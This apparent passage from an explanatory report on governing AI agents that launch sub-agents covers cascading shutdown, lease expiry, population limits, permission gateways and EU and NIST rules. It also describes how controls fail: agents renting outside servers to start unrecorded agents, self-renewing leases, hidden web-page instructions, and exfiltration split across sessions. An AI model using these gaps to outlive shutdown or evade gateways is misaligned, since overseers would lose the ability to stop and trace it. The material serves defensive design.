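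### Stopping a whole branch

Suppose Priya cancels the job on Wednesday. If the company stops only the assistant, the purchasing agent may still order a table. Reid and colleagues' first remedy for orphaned agents is cascading shutdown, in which stopping a parent also stops its descendants. The company could do this in four steps:

1. Block new launches throughout the branch.
2. Withdraw the permissions of every agent in it.
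3. Use the lineage records to find the running agents and end them.
4. Ask the hosts to confirm that none is still running.

If the company ended the agents before blocking launches, one of them might start another after the company had made its list.

Khan and Syed's design for permissions separates the authority an agent has received from the part it can use at a given moment. If an attacker takes over the furniture agent, the purchasing agent's credentials remain valid, so an ordinary check would still accept its orders. In this design, a warning about the furniture agent can restrict the purchasing agent too, while the room planner's other purchasing agent can still buy the screen. If the purchasing agent reads a web page with hidden instructions, the system also reassesses the related work of the agents above it.

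The design relies on other software to detect the attack and send the warning. It also rejects an agent's requests without ending the agent's process, so the agent could keep using computing time.

Cascading shutdown can also cause problems. If the room planner crashes, stopping its descendants could leave the company with chairs it has paid for but no delivery date. The company could instead let the assistant take over the planner's children, provided that it updates their records.

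Automatic expiry works even when nobody notices that an agent has lost its parent. A child must never expire later than its parent, because if every new agent got a fresh hour, each could launch a successor in its fifty-ninth minute and the line could continue forever. For long jobs, the parent or the gateway can renew a short lease. With a ten-minute lease, an orphaned agent lasts at most ten minutes, but a network fault of that length would also stop healthy agents. The servers in Dogariu and Pouwelse's simulation renewed their own leases, so they could run as long as they had money.

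A company also needs separate limits on the depth of the chain and the number of agents. If each agent can launch b others, and a chain can be d launches long, the largest possible population is

1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ

If each agent can launch five others, a depth limit of three allows 156 agents, including the first, and a limit of four allows 781. A depth limit alone would let one agent launch 10,000 others, and a limit on the number of agents alone would allow a hard-to-trace chain of 100. Muruaga's prototype limits depth and computing cost but doesn't count agents. The count should include agents that have stopped, since a limit of ten running at once still allows thousands in a day.

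### What these controls don't reach

An agent with permission to buy hosting could rent a server elsewhere and start a model there. The gateway would record the hosting purchase but might never record the new agent. Khan and Syed's guarantees explicitly exclude agents that reach tools without passing through a checkpoint. A company could forbid its agents to buy computing, but this would not affect Automatons or agents that criminals run.

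A thief who copies an ordinary token can use all of its authority, and the records will attribute the thief's actions to the wrong agent. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, published final guidelines in September on protecting tokens. Google ties an agent's identity to its environment, which prevents a thief from reusing the credentials elsewhere but helps less if the thief controls that environment. Early expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen token.

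Permitted acts can also be harmful in combination. For example, an agent that may read confidential files and send email can leak the files. Muruaga's gateway records what an agent has done and blocks combinations on a list. With the full list, it stopped all 544 data-stealing attacks in the InjecAgent benchmark. When Muruaga removed one pair of actions from the list, 39.9% of these attacks succeeded. Even with the full list, 60.4% of the benchmark's other attacks succeeded, because they needed only one harmful act that the agent was permitted to perform. An attacker can also have an agent read a file in one session and send it in another, since the gateway doesn't keep its record between sessions. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and named two main unsolved problems, limiting what permitted acts can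 add up to and enforcing permissions while an agent runs.

Withdrawing the purchasing agent's permissions doesn't stop a robot that has already been delivered. Someone has to switch the robot off, unless the manufacturer designed it to stop when its permission isn't renewed. That design would give the manufacturer control over a machine that someone else owns. The robot would also need a safe way to stop if it lost its connection while carrying a heavy box.

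### Laws and standards

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it has no separate category for agents that other agents create. Its preamble lists models that copy themselves or train other models as a possible risk but imposes no specific duty. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, although most of its duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as some used in courts or education. Those systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, but the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

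When an agent launches a sub-agent for part of a job, the two can naturally be read as one AI system, so the same companies remain responsible. The case is different if a college buys an agent to answer email and that agent builds another to rank applicants. Under a 2026 amendment to the Act, whoever changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on its provider's duties. The original provider must help with compliance unless it clearly ruled out adapting the system for high-risk use. Since the Act assigns these roles to people and organisations, the college would probably become the provider, even if none of its staff chose to make the change. This is uncertain because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, the Act doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its mandate.

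Draft EU guidelines from May 2026 would make it harder for sellers of general-purpose agents to avoid the duties that apply to high-risk uses. To avoid them, a seller would have to exclude those uses consistently in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if such uses were reasonably foreseeable.

In the United States, NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17, 2026, to promote industry-led standards, open-source protocols and security research. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* expects NIST to coordinate rather than mandate, so its claim that the initiative turned agent risk into a compliance obligation goes too far. In a related concept paper, NIST asked whether an agent's identity should be permanent or tied to a task, and how to issue and revoke its credentials, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept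 paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles on October 27, after more than 600 responses. Biometric Update summarises them in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. It should also leave records that it can't alter. In Priya's case, "whoever launched it" could mean the furniture agent, so the trace would have to continue back to her. NIST acknowledges that current standards don't fully meet every principle, and its practice guide was still to come.

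The 2026 Singapore Consensus, published in July with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, isn't binding either. Its ten principles for managing agents include traceable identity and interruptibility (the ability to stop an agent). It also lists intervening in a running agent as a research priority, which suggests that the contributors don't consider interruptibility solved. Casper and Mindermann note that when agents launch other agents, coordinating software can create, copy and destroy them so quickly that permanent credentials become impractical, and that these short-lived agents need temporary ones.
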